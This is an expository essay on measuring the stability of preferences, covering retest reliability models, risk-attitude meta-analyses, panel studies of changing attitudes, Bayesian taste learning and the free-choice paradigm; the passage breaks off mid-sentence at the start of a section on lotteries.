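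The share of measured change that is real varies between datasets. Valera gave 74 adults a knowledge test before and after a three-day course on family planning, and again six months later. The first two scores correlated at 0.59, but the estimated reliability was 0.98, so nearly all of the change in how people ranked was real. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied the method to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Attitude questions had an average reliability of 0.66, which means that repeated answers to a typical one would correlate at only about 0.66 even if nobody changed their mind. For fixed demographic and religious facts, such as the religion someone grew up in, the estimated stability was close to 1, as expected for facts that don't change.

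One reliability estimate, for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, was 10.0, though the maximum is 1. The presidency changed hands between the second and third waves, which probably left r13, the correlation between the first and third waves, close to zero. The reliability formula divides by r13, so a value near zero can produce an estimate far outside the possible range.

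Less dramatic failures are harder to spot. The method assumes that reliability is constant, that errors in different waves are unrelated, and that a person's position at wave 1 affects wave 3 only through wave 2. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that minor violations of the last assumption can badly bias the result, and that sampling error can be very large. In the worked example, raising r13 from 0.45 to 0.50 would increase the estimated stability from 0.90 to a perfect 1.00, and lowering r13 to 0.40 would reduce it to 0.80.

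### Allowing for a part that never changes

Heise's model also implies that retest correlations eventually fall to zero if people keep changing at a steady rate. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) objects that some influences on a person, such as genes, never change. Correlations would then level off above zero, but three waves of measurement are too few to show whether they do.

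Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, introduced a model that allows for both possibilities, the Meta-Analytic Stability and Change model, or MASC. Researchers fit it to retest correlations from many studies with different gaps between waves. The correlation between answers t years apart is

r(t) = rel × (change × (stabch^t − 1) + 1)

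Here rel is reliability, change is the share of the reliable variance that comes from changing factors, and stabch is the stability of those factors from one year to the next. With no gap between measurements (t = 0), the correlation equals rel. As the gap grows, the correlation falls toward rel × (1 − change). If change is 1, none of the reliable variance is permanent, and the equation reduces to rel × stabch^t, which is Heise's model with a constant rate of change.

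Suppose a measure has a reliability of 0.60, half of the variance in people's true preferences is permanent, and the other half comes from a changing part that correlates at 0.50 from one year to the next. The measured correlation is then 0.45 after one year and 0.375 after two, and it never falls below 0.30. Someone who applied Heise's formulas to three yearly waves would estimate a reliability of 0.54 and a yearly stability of 0.83. Both estimates look reasonable, but together they imply a correlation of 0.09 after ten years, when the true figure is 0.30.

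### Attitudes to risk over twenty years

The largest application to preferences is by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They gathered 358 measures of people's attitudes to risk from 33 panels with 579,114 respondents, and calculated 74,264 retest correlations over gaps of up to 20 years. The measures included people's ratings of how willing they are to take risks, their reports of how often they do risky things, and behavioural tasks such as choosing between gambles.

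| Kind of measure | Mean reliability | Least and most reliable domain | Average correlation with others of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | 0.61 | Work 0.52, recreation 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | 0.60 | Ethics 0.18, smoking 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | 0.25 | Insurance 0.21, investment 0.33 | 0.20 |

The kinds of measure differed much less in how they changed over time than in how reliable they were. All showed some change and a good deal of long-term stability. Self-rated willingness, smoking and drinking were most stable in middle age, while behavioural tasks showed no noticeable age pattern. Across all the correlations, the domain of life accounted for 13.5 per cent of the variation, the gap between waves for 6.8 per cent and age for 5.4 per cent. The panel the data came from accounted for 18.8 per cent, so unrecorded features of a panel, perhaps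 including how carefully its staff collected the data, may matter more than any of these.

When a task's retest correlation is 0.25, unstable choices may not mean that preferences have changed. Suppose an experimenter uses such a task to divide people into a bolder half and a more cautious half. If scores follow a bell curve, 42 per cent of people would land in the other half on a second test even if nobody had changed. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, put the correlation for choices between lotteries at about 0.2 after five years, with considerable uncertainty. At that correlation, 44 per cent would change halves, so five years seem to add two percentage points to the effect of error alone. For self-ratings, the five-year correlation was about 0.5.

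Attitudes to gambles may still change, since a task this noisy would miss a good deal of real change. Reliability also depends on how much people differ from one another, so if everyone felt much the same about lotteries, a task would have low reliability however carefully each person answered. These results are therefore consistent with Birnbaum, who questioned each student dozens of times and found real switches in many of them, which a single score per wave can't do.

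Even a real change in the choices someone makes in a task may not extend to the rest of their life. The average correlation between any two measures in Bagaïni and colleagues' data was 0.17, and between behavioural tasks and self-ratings it was 0.15. Measurement error partly explains these low correlations, because two measures with reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.61 can't correlate above the square root of their product, about 0.39. But 0.15 is well below that limit, and differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed. Tasks may partly test skill with numbers, so a person who starts choosing riskier lotteries may have become more willing to take risks or just better at arithmetic. Reports of behaviour also depend on opportunity, since people without cars do little risky driving.

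### Settled views and passing departures

Sociologists have asked a related question about attitudes. When someone gives a new answer, does it last? Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models. In the active-updating model, each answer starts from the last one, and anything new becomes part of the baseline:

y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

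In the settled-dispositions model, each person has a fixed level, U, and departures from it don't last:

y(t) = U + v(t)

The models disagree about how to predict a third answer. If people update, the second answer is the best guide and the first adds nothing. If they are settled, the first and second are equally good clues to U. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

expected y3 = α + φβ × y2 + (1 − φ)β × y1

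where β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third and φ is the weight on the more recent one. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled views, and a φ near 1 indicates updating.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from General Social Survey panels between 2006 and 2014, each with three interviews over four years. About 40 per cent of the questions showed no evidence of updating, and most values of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of those kept the new answer at the third. If people's dispositions were settled, about half, or 129, would have kept it anyway. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent, showed lasting change. This looks like an undercount. If real changers always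 keep their new answer and everyone else splits evenly, there must be 37 real changers for 147 people to keep it, which is still only 1.6 per cent of the sample.

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that their method is also weak at detecting slow change when answers are noisy. For the earlier example, with correlations of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45, Heise's model gives a stability of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.56, which implies lasting change at every wave. Putting the same correlations into Kiley and Vaisey's equation gives a φ of 0.58, within the range they found for most questions. A low φ is good evidence that lasting change is small compared with everything else that moves the answers, but not that there is none.

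Vaisey and Kiley's follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), fitted both models to all three waves at once and treated each question in each panel as a separate case. Of the 536 cases, 71 per cent favoured settled dispositions, 16 per cent favoured updating and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so changes in the answer should persist.

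The main reply, Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), used panels lasting up to 36 years and a model in which each person's answers could follow their own straight line over time. This model performed best on 297 of 428 questions, a model of settled dispositions on 112, and the original updating model on none. The two sides disagree less than these counts suggest, because the average person moved only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

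In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) argue that counting how many survey questions show change is the wrong approach, since a large enough sample will nearly always reveal some. They instead measured how much change there was in 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. For the median question, change within people made up 9.4 per cent of the variance left after removing error and passing fluctuations, and stable differences between people made up the rest. The highest share of change for any question was 26 per cent. These figures cover only the years of each survey, and the share was generally higher when the same question was followed for longer. They also count only change along a straight line, so a person who changed and then changed back would mostly be counted as fluctuating.

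### Shifts that everyone shares

All the correlations above measure people's positions relative to one another. If every diner in a town came to like meat less by exactly the same amount, the retest correlation would be 1, even though everyone's taste had changed. Mata and colleagues give intelligence as an example. People's ranking among others of the same age stays quite stable over decades, yet reasoning and memory decline considerably in old age. Self-rated willingness to take risks also falls with age, while people largely keep their places in the ranking.

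Kiley and Vaisey's φ also misses any shift that everyone makes together, because the constant α absorbs it. This matters for their claim that Americans' growing support for legal marijuana came mainly from younger generations replacing older ones rather than from individuals changing their minds. A low φ for that question would also fit a shift in which people of all ages moved together. Comparing averages for the same people across waves would help to show whether this happened. The 2021 follow-up made that kind of check for its questions as a whole, and a model with no updating and no movement in the average fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably.

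Even a lasting change may have little to do with what people value. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ of any question, and φ reached 0.95 in the panel where the president changed between the first two waves. Someone who trusted one president and not the next may have held the same political values throughout. Churchgoing also shows lasting change, and Kiley and Vaisey suggest that the friends people make at church help keep them attending. The interviews may also prompt people to form a view, which Kiley and Vaisey count as updating like any other. A man who stops attending church gives the same answers in every wave whether he has lost his faith or can no longer manage the steps, though he is likely to wish he could go back only in the second case.

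## Learning about the world and about one's own tastes

Someone who gives a new answer and sticks to it may have learned something without any change in what they like. They can learn about the option or about themselves. A diner who hears that a restaurant has a better cook learns what will be on her plate, while a diner who tries aubergine for the first time learns how much she enjoys it. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, call the first kind institutional learning and the second value learning, terms they take from Braga and Starmer. Their example is celeriac, which one of the three expected to dislike but liked after trying it.

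A single meal can teach a diner about both the world and her own tastes, which makes the two kinds of learning hard to separate. If her first aubergine dish disappoints her, the cook may have prepared it badly or she may dislike aubergine. To find out which, she needs to vary one cause without the other, for example by trying aubergine from a cook she already trusts. An observer can also check whether other people at her table change their orders, since news about the cook should affect everyone's orders, while what she learns about her own palate should affect only hers.

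### A fixed liking, learned one meal at a time

Suppose the diner has a fixed liking for the vegetarian dish but doesn't know what it is. Her best estimate is 1, with a variance of 4, so she thinks the true figure could easily be 2 higher or lower. Each time she eats the dish, her enjoyment equals her true liking plus a random element, also with a variance of 4, because some evenings go better than others. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the variance that remains after n meals:

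V(n) = 1 / (1/4 + n/4) = 4 / (n + 1)

Her remaining uncertainty is 2 after one meal, 1 after three and 0.5 after seven. The nth meal changes her estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + (enjoyment − old estimate) / (n + 1)

Her first vegetarian meal moves her estimate by half the difference between how much she enjoys it and how much she expected to, while the seventh moves it by only an eighth of that difference. She knows that meat is worth 3 to her. Her estimate for vegetarian food starts at 1, so if the first meal is worth more than 5 to her, her estimate passes 3 and she switches. If her estimate is still 1 before the seventh meal, that meal would have to be worth more than 17 to make her switch.

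People learning about a fixed taste should therefore make smaller updates and switch less often as they gain experience. This pattern isn't expected when the taste itself keeps changing. If her true liking also shifted at random between meals, with a variance of 2, her uncertainty would fall to 2 after each meal and return to 4 before the next, so every meal would move her estimate by half of the surprise, however many she had eaten.

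### Learning has no foreseeable direction

For a person with correct beliefs, the estimated value of an option is what mathematicians call a martingale: its expected value tomorrow is its value today. The proof takes one line. Let u be the diner's true liking and s what she might experience tomorrow. If she experiences s, her estimate will be the sum of u × P(u given s) over all possible values of u. Averaging over the possible experiences gives

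Σₛ P(s) Σᵤ u P(u given s) = Σᵤ u P(u)

because P(s) × P(u given s) is the joint probability of u and s, and adding that up over every s leaves P(u). The right-hand side is today's estimate.

The result holds even when one meal doesn't settle whether the diner likes the dish. As before, there is a 20 per cent chance that the dish is worth 5 to her and an 80 per cent chance that it is worth 0, so she estimates its value at 1. If it is worth 5 to her, she has an 80 per cent chance of enjoying any one meal, and otherwise a 30 per cent chance. Overall, she has a 40 per cent chance of enjoying tomorrow's meal, which would raise her estimate to 2, and a 60 per cent chance of not enjoying it, which would lower her estimate to 1/3. The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 1, the same as her current estimate.

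This rules out a rise or fall that she could have predicted, but a rise can still look inevitable afterwards, since people who do like the dish will mostly revise upwards. To test for the property, researchers need many people or many options, and they must measure how much people value each option as well as what they choose.

Choices alone can mislead because the share of people choosing an option may change predictably while its average valuation stays the same. If meat is worth 3 to a thousand diners who share those beliefs and always order what they currently value most, none of them will order the vegetarian dish. Once they have had enough free samples to learn how much they like it, 200 find that it is worth 5 and switch, so its share rises from zero to 20 per cent. If meat were worth only 0.5, all of them would start with the vegetarian dish and 800 would abandon it after the samples,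 so its share would fall from 100 per cent to 20. In both cases, their average valuation of the vegetarian dish is 1 before and after the samples.

The value of having a choice also rises predictably. Before the samples, a diner who values meat at 3 expects a dinner worth 3. After them, her dinner is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 on average, because she can switch if she likes the dish and go back to meat if she doesn't.

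Assuming that people start with correct beliefs is a strong condition. If most people expect to like vegetables less than they actually do, tasting them will raise average valuations even if tastes stay the same. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2005 review by Wilson and Gilbert that found systematic errors in how people forecast their own happiness. A predictable trend in average valuations is therefore evidence against learning from correct beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs were wrong or the tastes changed.

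Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, distinguish consolidating a taste, where someone gets closer to a fixed ideal, from acquiring one, where the ideal itself changes. For example, new beer drinkers tend to prefer light, sweet beers, while experienced drinkers tend to prefer heavy, bitter ones. Newcomers have usually heard that people come to like bitter beer, so they could expect the change. If they still dislike bitter beer at first, learning about a fixed taste is a poor explanation of the change.

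### Discovering a taste by trying things

In economics, the discovered preference hypothesis, from Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people already have a stable ranking of options and find out what it is through experience. On this view, people's early choices are unstable because they are still learning their ranking, and feedback helps them learn it. But to learn about an option, a person has to try it, which means giving up something else.

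The diner gives up an expected 2 by ordering one vegetarian dinner, the difference between 3 and 1. Suppose that one dinner would settle whether she likes the dish. Knowing would then gain her an expected 0.4 at every later dinner, so she should try it only if more than five dinners would follow. If she is in town for a month of weekly dinners, she should never order it, even though there is a one in five chance that she would prefer it to meat. This is incomplete learning, because she may be missing her favourite dish even though she makes no mistake and her choices are perfectly steady.

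Delaney and colleagues tested how people handle this trade-off in an online game, which 646 people completed. Each round, players spent a budget on bread and whichever of ten imaginary fruits were available. Bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, which the player didn't know. The screen showed a starting guess, which was the true value plus a random error of up to 25 points either way for some players and up to 49 for others. Buying one unit revealed the true value. Some people played for 10 rounds and others for 20.

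Players tried fruits quickly at first and then slowed down. By the end, 15.9 per cent of players with ten rounds and 50.2 per cent of those with 20 had tried everything. Among the players with 20 rounds, 75 per cent tried nothing new in the last five, yet only 58 per cent had by then tried every fruit that was better than bread. The 20-round players earned 95.4 per cent of the possible points in the final round. Carelessness doesn't explain the shortfall, because players whose final choice was the best one given the values on their screen did no better than the rest.

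As one would expect, people more often missed fruits that seldom appeared or that had low starting guesses. Those with 20 rounds had the most to gain from tasting early, but they tried no more fruits in the first round than those with ten. Players also contradicted their earlier choices less often as the game went on, though this decline appears only when the first five rounds are left out, since at the start there are few earlier choices to contradict.

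Delaney and colleagues also report a growing pessimism. The values on players' screens were right on average at the start, but by round 20 they were 2 points too low overall and 15 points too low for untried fruits. Players tried the fruits that looked good, so they corrected the guesses that were too high but not the low ones. This doesn't contradict the martingale property, because the starting guesses weren't correct beliefs. They could be as high as 129, although no fruit was worth more than 80. The pessimism comes from taking these first impressions at face value. Someone who knew the range and allowed for it would have lowered high guesses and raised low ones, and would have shown no average bias at any stage, whichever fruits they tried. The study also recorded only the numbers on the screen and didn't ask players what they believed.

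The experiment assumes the discovery hypothesis and doesn't test it, because the software assigned every fruit a value before anyone tried it. The game does show that stable choices are weak evidence of self-knowledge, since people who stop trying things stop learning, and their choices look settled whether or not they know their own tastes. This applies to the long-run stability found in panel studies, and to an AI assistant that learns someone's tastes from a record of their usual orders.

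### Growing more consistent with practice

Hoeffler and Ariely looked for the process in real experiences, using annoying noises that few people were likely to have opinions about. In one study, 84 students began with 20 practice trials. Some only read descriptions of the noises, and others also heard them. A third group made easy choices in which one noise was plainly better, and a fourth made hard choices, such as between a louder noise and a longer one. Everyone then made 45 choices between pairs drawn from ten new noises, hearing the one they picked each time, and finally rated all ten. A choice counted as a violation if the person later rated the rejected noise higher.

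Violations fell as people made more choices. In the group that had heard the noises without choosing, they dropped from 35 per cent of the first nine choices to 21 per cent of the last nine. Only the hard-choice group showed no significant decline, and Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing real trade-offs stabilises preferences fastest. The evidence for this is weak, because the total number of violations didn't differ significantly between the groups they compared. The result for confidence is clearer. People who had practised on easy choices were surer of their preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, but there was no sign that they were more consistent.

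In another of their studies, 39 students made twelve choices, each from a set of three microwave ovens, and then rated all the models. The share of choices that violated these ratings fell from 60 per cent in the first half to 49 per cent in the second, and decisions became faster. Picking at random would violate the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students started close to chance and were still not far from it in the second half.

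Both studies have the weakness that they judge every choice against ratings made at the end, and later choices are closer to those ratings in time. If preferences drifted at a constant pace throughout, later choices would also disagree less with the final ratings.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, avoid this problem by checking whether each person's answers within a round are consistent with one another. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. The share whose answers all fitted a single strict ranking rose from 34 per cent in the first round to 57.5 per cent in the last. The share who made circular or otherwise intransitive choices fell from 25 per cent to 12, and the average decision time fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1. People could also postpone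 a choice for a small fee, and the share who did so at least once in a round stayed at about 15 per cent, so practice didn't seem to help with the menus that people found hardest to compare.

Dohmen and Gerasimou report that earlier experiments gave mixed results. Hey questioned 53 people in five sessions on different days and offered no evidence that they became more rational. Van de Kuilen and Wakker found that people moved towards expected utility when they saw the outcomes of their choices, but not when they could only think about them. Birnbaum and Schmidt found that violations declined among 54 students even without feedback.

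At the end of the Bonn and St Andrews sessions, people who had answered a two-lottery question differently in the first and last rounds saw it again. They weren't told which answer they had given in which round, and 71 per cent preferred their last choice, while 25.5 per cent preferred their first. This fits the idea that they had learned what they liked, but they may also have remembered their latest answer or applied whatever rule they had settled on.

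A subject could easily find such a rule in this experiment. The lotteries' chances of paying nothing ranged from 10 to 62.5 per cent. Someone who always took the lottery least likely to pay nothing would have a clear answer to 13 of the 15 menus. The other two menus are ties under the rule, and whatever she chose there, all 15 answers would fit a single ranking. She would get faster and more consistent while attending to less. People who were indifferent between two lotteries would also look more rational once they began always picking the same one.

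### Orderly choices around an arbitrary start

Many psychologists hold that people construct preferences when asked for them, out of whatever the situation provides, and doubt that there is an existing ranking to discover. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), argue that people base their first valuation on something accidental and then keep later ones consistent with it.

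Researchers asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might actually have to buy it. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above a trackball. They seemed to know which product they wanted more without knowing how much either was worth to them.

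Digits in a social security number carry no information about keyboards, so a Bayesian learner would ignore them. Ariely and colleagues tested whether people take a price from an experimenter as a hint. They had 44 students listen to three unpleasant noises in turn and consider a different payment for each. Half saw 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the rest saw the same amounts in reverse. By the third noise both groups had seen all three amounts, so the order shouldn't have mattered if people were treating them as hints. But the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents to hear the last noise again, while the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63.

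Experience didn't remove the effect either. In another experiment, with 132 people, those who first considered a payment of 10 cents for hearing a noise later asked for an average of 40 cents, while those who first considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer noises, but the gap between them showed no sign of closing over nine rounds. When 53 students bid against one another in small auctions, bids within each group drew closer together, but their level still depended on the group's starting figure.

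The arbitrary part of a preference may be limited to the rate at which people trade one thing for another. The starting figures had no detectable effect on how people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus, or on whether they preferred it to having a finger squeezed in a vise. The vise test had only 44 participants, however, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The figures did affect trade-offs, even when no money was involved. People who had first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to a nasty drink would later accept up to 82 seconds of it to avoid drinking, while those who had first considered three minutes would accept up to 162 seconds. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec also report in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that some people can't say whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

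Researchers dispute how large these effects are. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that a different team's reported failure to replicate was consistent with the original findings. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) reviewed 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and report that early results were strong and consistent but later ones were weaker and less consistent. The figures from the business class are therefore a poor guide to how arbitrary people's valuations of everyday products usually are.

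### Discovery, construction or simplification

People may become more consistent and decide faster because they are discovering a taste, defending an arbitrary first answer or falling back on a simple rule. Birnbaum's student whose choices between gambles ended up circular was perfectly consistent from one session to the next, probably because they used a shortcut. Hoeffler and Ariely think that people construct preferences when a product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience, while Dohmen and Gerasimou leave open which process they observed. Choosing something may also change how much people like it, a possibility that has its own experimental literature.

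Discovery, unlike construction, predicts that people who start in different places should converge. Suppose two diners in the Bayesian model above like the vegetarian dish equally, but their first estimates differ by 2. The expected gap between them is 1 after each has eaten it once, 0.5 after three meals and 0.25 after seven. If they are instead sticking to their first answers, the gap will persist while each becomes more consistent. The noise experiments followed the second pattern, but they left little room for discovery. Everyone had heard the noise before naming a price, so there was little left to learn about how unpleasant it was, and nothing in the experiment could teach them what avoiding it was worth in cents.

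An experimenter can detect a simple rule by adding questions where the rule and the supposed preference would lead to different choices. For example, someone who chooses only by the chance of winning nothing will refuse a lottery with a slightly higher chance of nothing, even if its prize is far larger. A study could separate all three accounts if it randomised people's starting points, gave them repeated experience of the options and then asked these questions. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave everyone the same first round, while Ariely and colleagues varied the starting point but mostly used noises that people had already heard.

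## Whether past choices change preferences or only reveal them

People who chose something last time tend to choose it again. Choosing it may have made them like it more, but the same pattern appears when people have different preferences that never change. Suppose half the diners in a town order meat with probability 0.9 every week, and the other half with probability 0.1. Nine in ten of those who order meat this week come from the first half, so the chance that one of them orders it again next week is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For someone who orders vegetarian this week, the chance of ordering meat next week is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. One week's order helps predict the next because it is evidence of which half a diner belongs to, even though it has no effect on what they order later.

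Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, trace this problem back at least to the economist James Heckman in 1981. Heckman studied labour markets, where a spell without a job may make later unemployment more likely, or may only pick out people who find jobs hard to get. He called a real effect of the past state dependence, and lasting differences between people heterogeneity. The "state" is whatever a person's past has left behind, rather than a passing condition such as hunger or hot weather. In slides with the same title, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki distinguish two kinds of real effect. Past consumption can change preferences by creating a habit or a wish for variety, or it can change beliefs by teaching the person something.

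A longer record sometimes helps tell fixed preferences from habits. If the diners have fixed odds, the sequence of their past choices doesn't help predict the next one. Someone who had one meat dish and one vegetarian dish in the last two weeks is equally likely to come from either half of the town, so her chance of choosing meat is 0.5 whichever dish came last. In a second town, where everyone forms habits and repeats last week's choice with probability 0.82, her chance of choosing meat is 0.82 if meat came last and 0.18 if the vegetarian dish did.

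But in a third town, tastes change on their own. Each week a diner keeps last week's taste with probability 0.64 and otherwise gets a new one, which is equally likely to favour either dish. She always orders her favourite, so she repeats her order with probability 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82. Her record has the same statistics as one from the town of habits, however long we watch.

Someone has to run an experiment to tell these two towns apart. Suppose the restaurants serve a random half of their customers meat one week, serve the rest vegetables, and let everyone choose again the week after. If eating meat forms the habit, 82 per cent of those given it will then order it, compared with 50 per cent if tastes move on their own. However, this experiment wouldn't detect an effect of choosing as opposed to eating, and psychologists have mostly been interested in the effect of choosing.

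### Rate, choose, rate again

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each choose one of two products to keep, and then asked them to rate the products again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one. Brehm explained this "spreading" by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has just given up a good toaster feels better if she decides it wasn't so good. Many later studies used the same procedure, which psychologists call the free-choice paradigm.

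It has the same flaw as the inference about the diners. Suppose a woman rates two products 5, but ratings are imprecise, and the true value of each to her is equally likely to be 4 or 6. She chooses the one she really prefers, or either one if they are equal. There are four equally likely cases:

| True values | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
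| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If her second ratings are right on average, the chosen product's rating rises from 5 to 5.5 and the rejected one's falls from 5 to 4.5, even though her preferences haven't changed. Her choice gave the experimenter information that the first ratings didn't contain, and the second ratings reflect that information.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen made this criticism in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). They offered a mathematical proof that the procedure produces spreading even when preferences are perfectly stable. They also ran an experiment in which some participants evaluated the items twice before choosing anything. These participants' evaluations still spread apart in the direction of their later choice, which can't have caused the spreading.

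Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi replied in *Choice-Induced Preference Change and the Free-Choice Paradigm: A Clarification* (2015) that the proof was wrong as stated and needs further assumptions. Spreading can fail to appear. Suppose a woman rates one product 6 and another 4, and because extreme ratings tend to contain some error, products with those ratings are really worth 5.5 and 4.5 on average. If she nearly always chooses the first, the gap between the chosen and rejected products will shrink from 2 to about 1 when she rates them again. So the artefact can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which pairs the experimenter picks. But experimenters have usually wanted difficult choices and picked products with similar ratings, as in the table, and the criticism holds for those pairs.

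One way to correct for the artefact is to use Chen and Risen's second group as a control. If people who choose between the two ratings show a spread of 1.4 and people who choose after both show a spread of 1, the effect of choosing is 0.4. This correction may be too strict, because people in the control group choose just after giving their second ratings. If they remember those ratings and choose to match, their spread will be too large.

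Another remedy is to use a first choice that can't reveal a preference. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan had people choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too briefly to read. The screen actually showed no destinations, so people couldn't choose by preference. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice. A meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) of 43 studies with corrected designs found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

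### False memories of choosing, and real money

Choice-blindness experiments mislead people about what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces, asked which was more attractive, and used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. In a later study, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), participants chose again from the same pairs, and the false feedback made them more likely to pick the face they had first rejected.

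The free-choice artefact can't produce that result. If the first choice only revealed a preference, people should have gone back to the face they had really chosen. Instead, their mistaken belief about which face they had chosen influenced their next choice. It's less clear that they came to find that face more attractive, since someone who thinks she chose it a few minutes ago might choose it again to be consistent.

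By contrast, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2023), an experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granic using lotteries with money prizes, found no support for the idea that choosing a lottery makes people favour it later. They paid people according to their decisions and arranged the first choices so that which lottery a person picked was effectively random, without deceiving anyone. They preregistered their analysis and had a large online sample.

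The two sets of results differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Most of the positive studies asked for ratings of faces, holidays or consumer goods, and participants lost nothing by inflating a rating. Preferences between lotteries had room to change too, since Agranov and Ortoleva's students wavered constantly when neither lottery was clearly better. Dissonance theory might also predict no effect after a first choice that an experimenter has arranged, because such a choice needn't involve giving up anything attractive. The holiday study is a problem for that explanation, since it found an effect even though participants gave up nothing they could see. So far, the evidence suggests that believing one has chosen something can raise its rating, but there is little evidence that this affects decisions about money. An experiment that randomised both the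 kind of item and whether people's answers had consequences would help more than another study of either type.

### Utilities that move by themselves

Frick and colleagues instead assumed that past choices have no effect on preferences and worked out how much history dependence could still arise. Their model extends the random-preference account, in which a person always picks what she wants at that moment. She has one utility function this week, U₀, and another next week, U₁, and the analyst sees only her choices. The two functions may be identical, unrelated or anything in between, as long as her choices don't affect them.

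Let ρ₀(x; A₀) be the share of people who pick x from the menu A₀ this week, and let ρ₁(y; A₁ | A₀, x) be the share of those people who pick y from A₁ next week. Then

ρ₀(x; A₀) = P(U₀ ranks x highest in A₀)

ρ₁(y; A₁ | A₀, x) = P(U₁ ranks y highest in A₁, given that U₀ ranks x highest in A₀)

In the second line, the earlier choice is only evidence about U₀. In an example from Frick and colleagues, someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican again in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat in 2016, because political preferences last.

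If the past matters only as evidence, two histories that provide the same evidence must lead to the same later choices. The model's two main axioms each describe a case of this. The first is contraction history independence:

if A₀ is part of B₀ and ρ₀(x; A₀) = ρ₀(x; B₀), then ρ₁(·; A₁ | A₀, x) = ρ₁(·; A₁ | B₀, x)

If adding options to the first menu takes no customers from x, the people who chose x must later make the same choices as they would have made without the additions. In the paper's example, two shops have customers with the same mix of preferences. Both sell ordinary milk and an organic brand, and for one week the second shop also sells another organic brand. The following figures come from the slides, with the milk labels added.

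| First purchase | Shop 1: share | Shop 1: buy ordinary next week | Shop 2: share | Shop 2: buy ordinary next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| First organic brand | 20% | 60% | 15% | 65% |
| Second organic brand | not sold | – | 5% | 45% |

None of the people who bought ordinary milk at the first shop preferred the brand it didn't stock. Anyone who did would have bought that brand at the second shop, and the share for ordinary milk there would have been below 80 per cent. The two groups of ordinary-milk buyers therefore have the same preferences and must return to ordinary milk at the same rate. The organic buyers can differ from row to row because the new brand split them up, but together they still buy ordinary milk 60 per cent of the time: (15 × 65 + 5 × 45)/20 = 60.

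A violation would mean that merely seeing the extra brand changed what people bought later, which psychologists call a mere exposure effect. Habit formation would not violate the axiom. If buying ordinary milk made people fonder of it, the figure of 90 per cent might rise to 95, but it would rise in both shops. Data that satisfy the axiom are therefore no evidence against habit formation.

### Using lotteries to separate choosing from getting

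The second axiom, linear history independence, concerns people who choose between lotteries. In its simplest form,

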